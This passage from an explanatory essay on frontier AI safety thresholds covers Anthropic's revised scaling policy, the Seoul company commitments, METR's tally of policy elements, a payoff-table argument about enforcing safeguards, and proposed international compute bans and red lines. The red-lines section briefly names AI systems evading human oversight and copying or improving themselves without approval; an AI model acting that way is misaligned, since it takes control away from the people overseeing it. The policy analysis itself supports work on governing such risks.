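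Anthropic gives reasons for each of these decisions. It says its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that the few employees able to steal a model do not add much to the risks that ASL-3 addresses. Its main argument for version 3.0 is that if one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Supporters of the change add that a company that must pause when it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find one, so it may assess its models more honestly if the consequences are milder.

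These reasons could be sound even though the change also benefits Anthropic. They support dropping an unconditional promise to pause more strongly than they support letting the company decide whether its conditions apply. Version 3.0 does provide for outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports, but in February the company's models were not yet capable enough for a review to be required.

### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

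In May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company set its own threshold instead of requiring a common one. Each company promised to take advice from "trusted actors", such as its home government, and to explain how it set the threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

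Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a safety policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted what the policies had in common:

| Element | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for changing the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights | 11 |
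| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Only six of the twelve companies' policies contain all nine elements. All twelve companies reserve the right to change their policies, and four do not say when they would stop developing a model. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

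The companies agree most about the risk from chemical and biological weapons. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve policies cover one or both in some form, six cover AI that automates AI research, and only two cover the manipulation of people. It may help that international treaties had already singled out these weapons, which makes them a focal point in Schelling's sense.

These counts overstate the agreement because the companies' biological thresholds use different baselines. METR also counted an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which still covered hacking.

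### A minimum that companies may exceed

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. A company could require safeguards earlier than this but not later. They argue that when each company uses its own definitions, a company with weak requirements can claim to be as careful as its rivals, which puts pressure on those rivals to weaken their own requirements. Google has said that its framework will reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

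A voluntary minimum standard may change very little. Suppose three companies require safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack in 5, 20 and 50 per cent of attempts, respectively. All three could accept a standard that requires safeguards at 50 per cent without changing anything. A standard set at 20 per cent would affect only the third company, which has the most reason to refuse it.

Even a minimum that every company prefers may not last without enforcement. Suppose that two companies' yearly profits, in millions of dollars, depend on whether they keep their safeguards:

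| | B keeps safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A: 80, B: 80 | A: 30, B: 110 |
| **A drops them** | A: 110, B: 30 | A: 60, B: 60 |

Companies A and B would rather both keep their safeguards than both drop them. But each earns $30 million more by dropping its own, whatever the other does. A fine of $40 million would outweigh this gain only if the chance of proving a violation were above 75 per cent. If a vague threshold let auditors prove half of all violations, the expected fine would be $20 million and both companies would still drop their safeguards. Both would keep them under a clearer threshold that let auditors prove 90 per cent of violations, because the expected fine would then be $36 million.

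Anterola and colleagues accept that their common minimum needs an oversight body that can impose consequences. They also think companies are not ready to agree on every level of danger. They could not set a common minimum at OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks because neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent level.

### Limits between states

In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to develop proposals for common thresholds before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named two abilities that could pose severe risks: helping "non-state actors" to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. No signatory had to give up weapons research of its own, which probably made the wording easier to accept. China attended the summit but is not among the signatories. The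 closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

Researchers and campaigners have proposed stricter international limits. The four proposed bans mentioned earlier, on training above a stated amount of compute, all use exact powers of ten, as Schelling would have expected, but they don't all use the same one. The lowest limit, 10^24 operations, would forbid repeating the 2024 training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 38 times as much compute. The highest, 10^27, would allow runs up to 26 times as large as that one.

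Other proposals set *red lines*, things that no AI system may do or be able to do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they do not seem to have done so.

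Red lines resemble the rule against gas, but violations of some would be much harder to detect. Soldiers know when someone has used gas on them. Whether evaluators find that a system can copy itself depends partly on how they test it, and a government might never learn of a test in another country's laboratory. A ban on self-improvement would also have to define the term, since developers already use AI models to write code for later models. A ban on an act, such as releasing a system that copies itself, would be easier to check than a ban on an ability, but a government might discover a violation only after the harm had begun.

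The United States and China have at least begun regular talks about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's statement calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but the two governments do not seem to have announced a common threshold by December.

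### Facts, values and costs

Two governments discussing a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations may disagree about facts, such as whether a run has exceeded the limit or whether larger models help people make pathogens. They may disagree about values, because one cares more about preventing a catastrophe and the other about developing new medicines sooner. They may also disagree about who bears the burden. If one country can already train at 10^27 operations and the other cannot get beyond 10^26, the ban takes away the first country's lead and does not restrict the second for now.

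A clearer threshold can reduce disagreement about whether someone has crossed it. Better instruments eventually reduced this kind of disagreement over nuclear tests, and a shared testing procedure could do the same for AI models. But a clearer threshold does much less to settle whether crossing it is dangerous.

A clear threshold may let governments agree on a limit without resolving their differences in values. One government could accept 10^26 operations because it fears a catastrophe, and another because it wants to protect its smaller companies from a lower limit. This works only while the number falls within the range that each can tolerate. A government that thinks any limit on AI research is worse than the danger will reject even a clear one.

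A precise threshold can worsen disputes over what each party would lose, because the parties can calculate their losses. In Seoul, 27 countries could promise to develop thresholds partly because nobody had yet proposed a number that would stop any of their companies. Anthropic's experience also suggests that clearer tests would not have been enough, since it blamed not only the ambiguity of its thresholds but also the political climate and the need for safeguards that one company could not provide alone. Even with a perfect test, it would have faced a costly pause that its rivals had not agreed to join.

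Negotiators can do more to reduce the burdens of a threshold by changing the terms that accompany it. They could phase in a limit, let the poorer country use the richer one's models, or make each country's duties begin only when inspectors confirm that the other has complied. The leading country would still want something in return for giving up its lead, and the two would have to bargain over how much.
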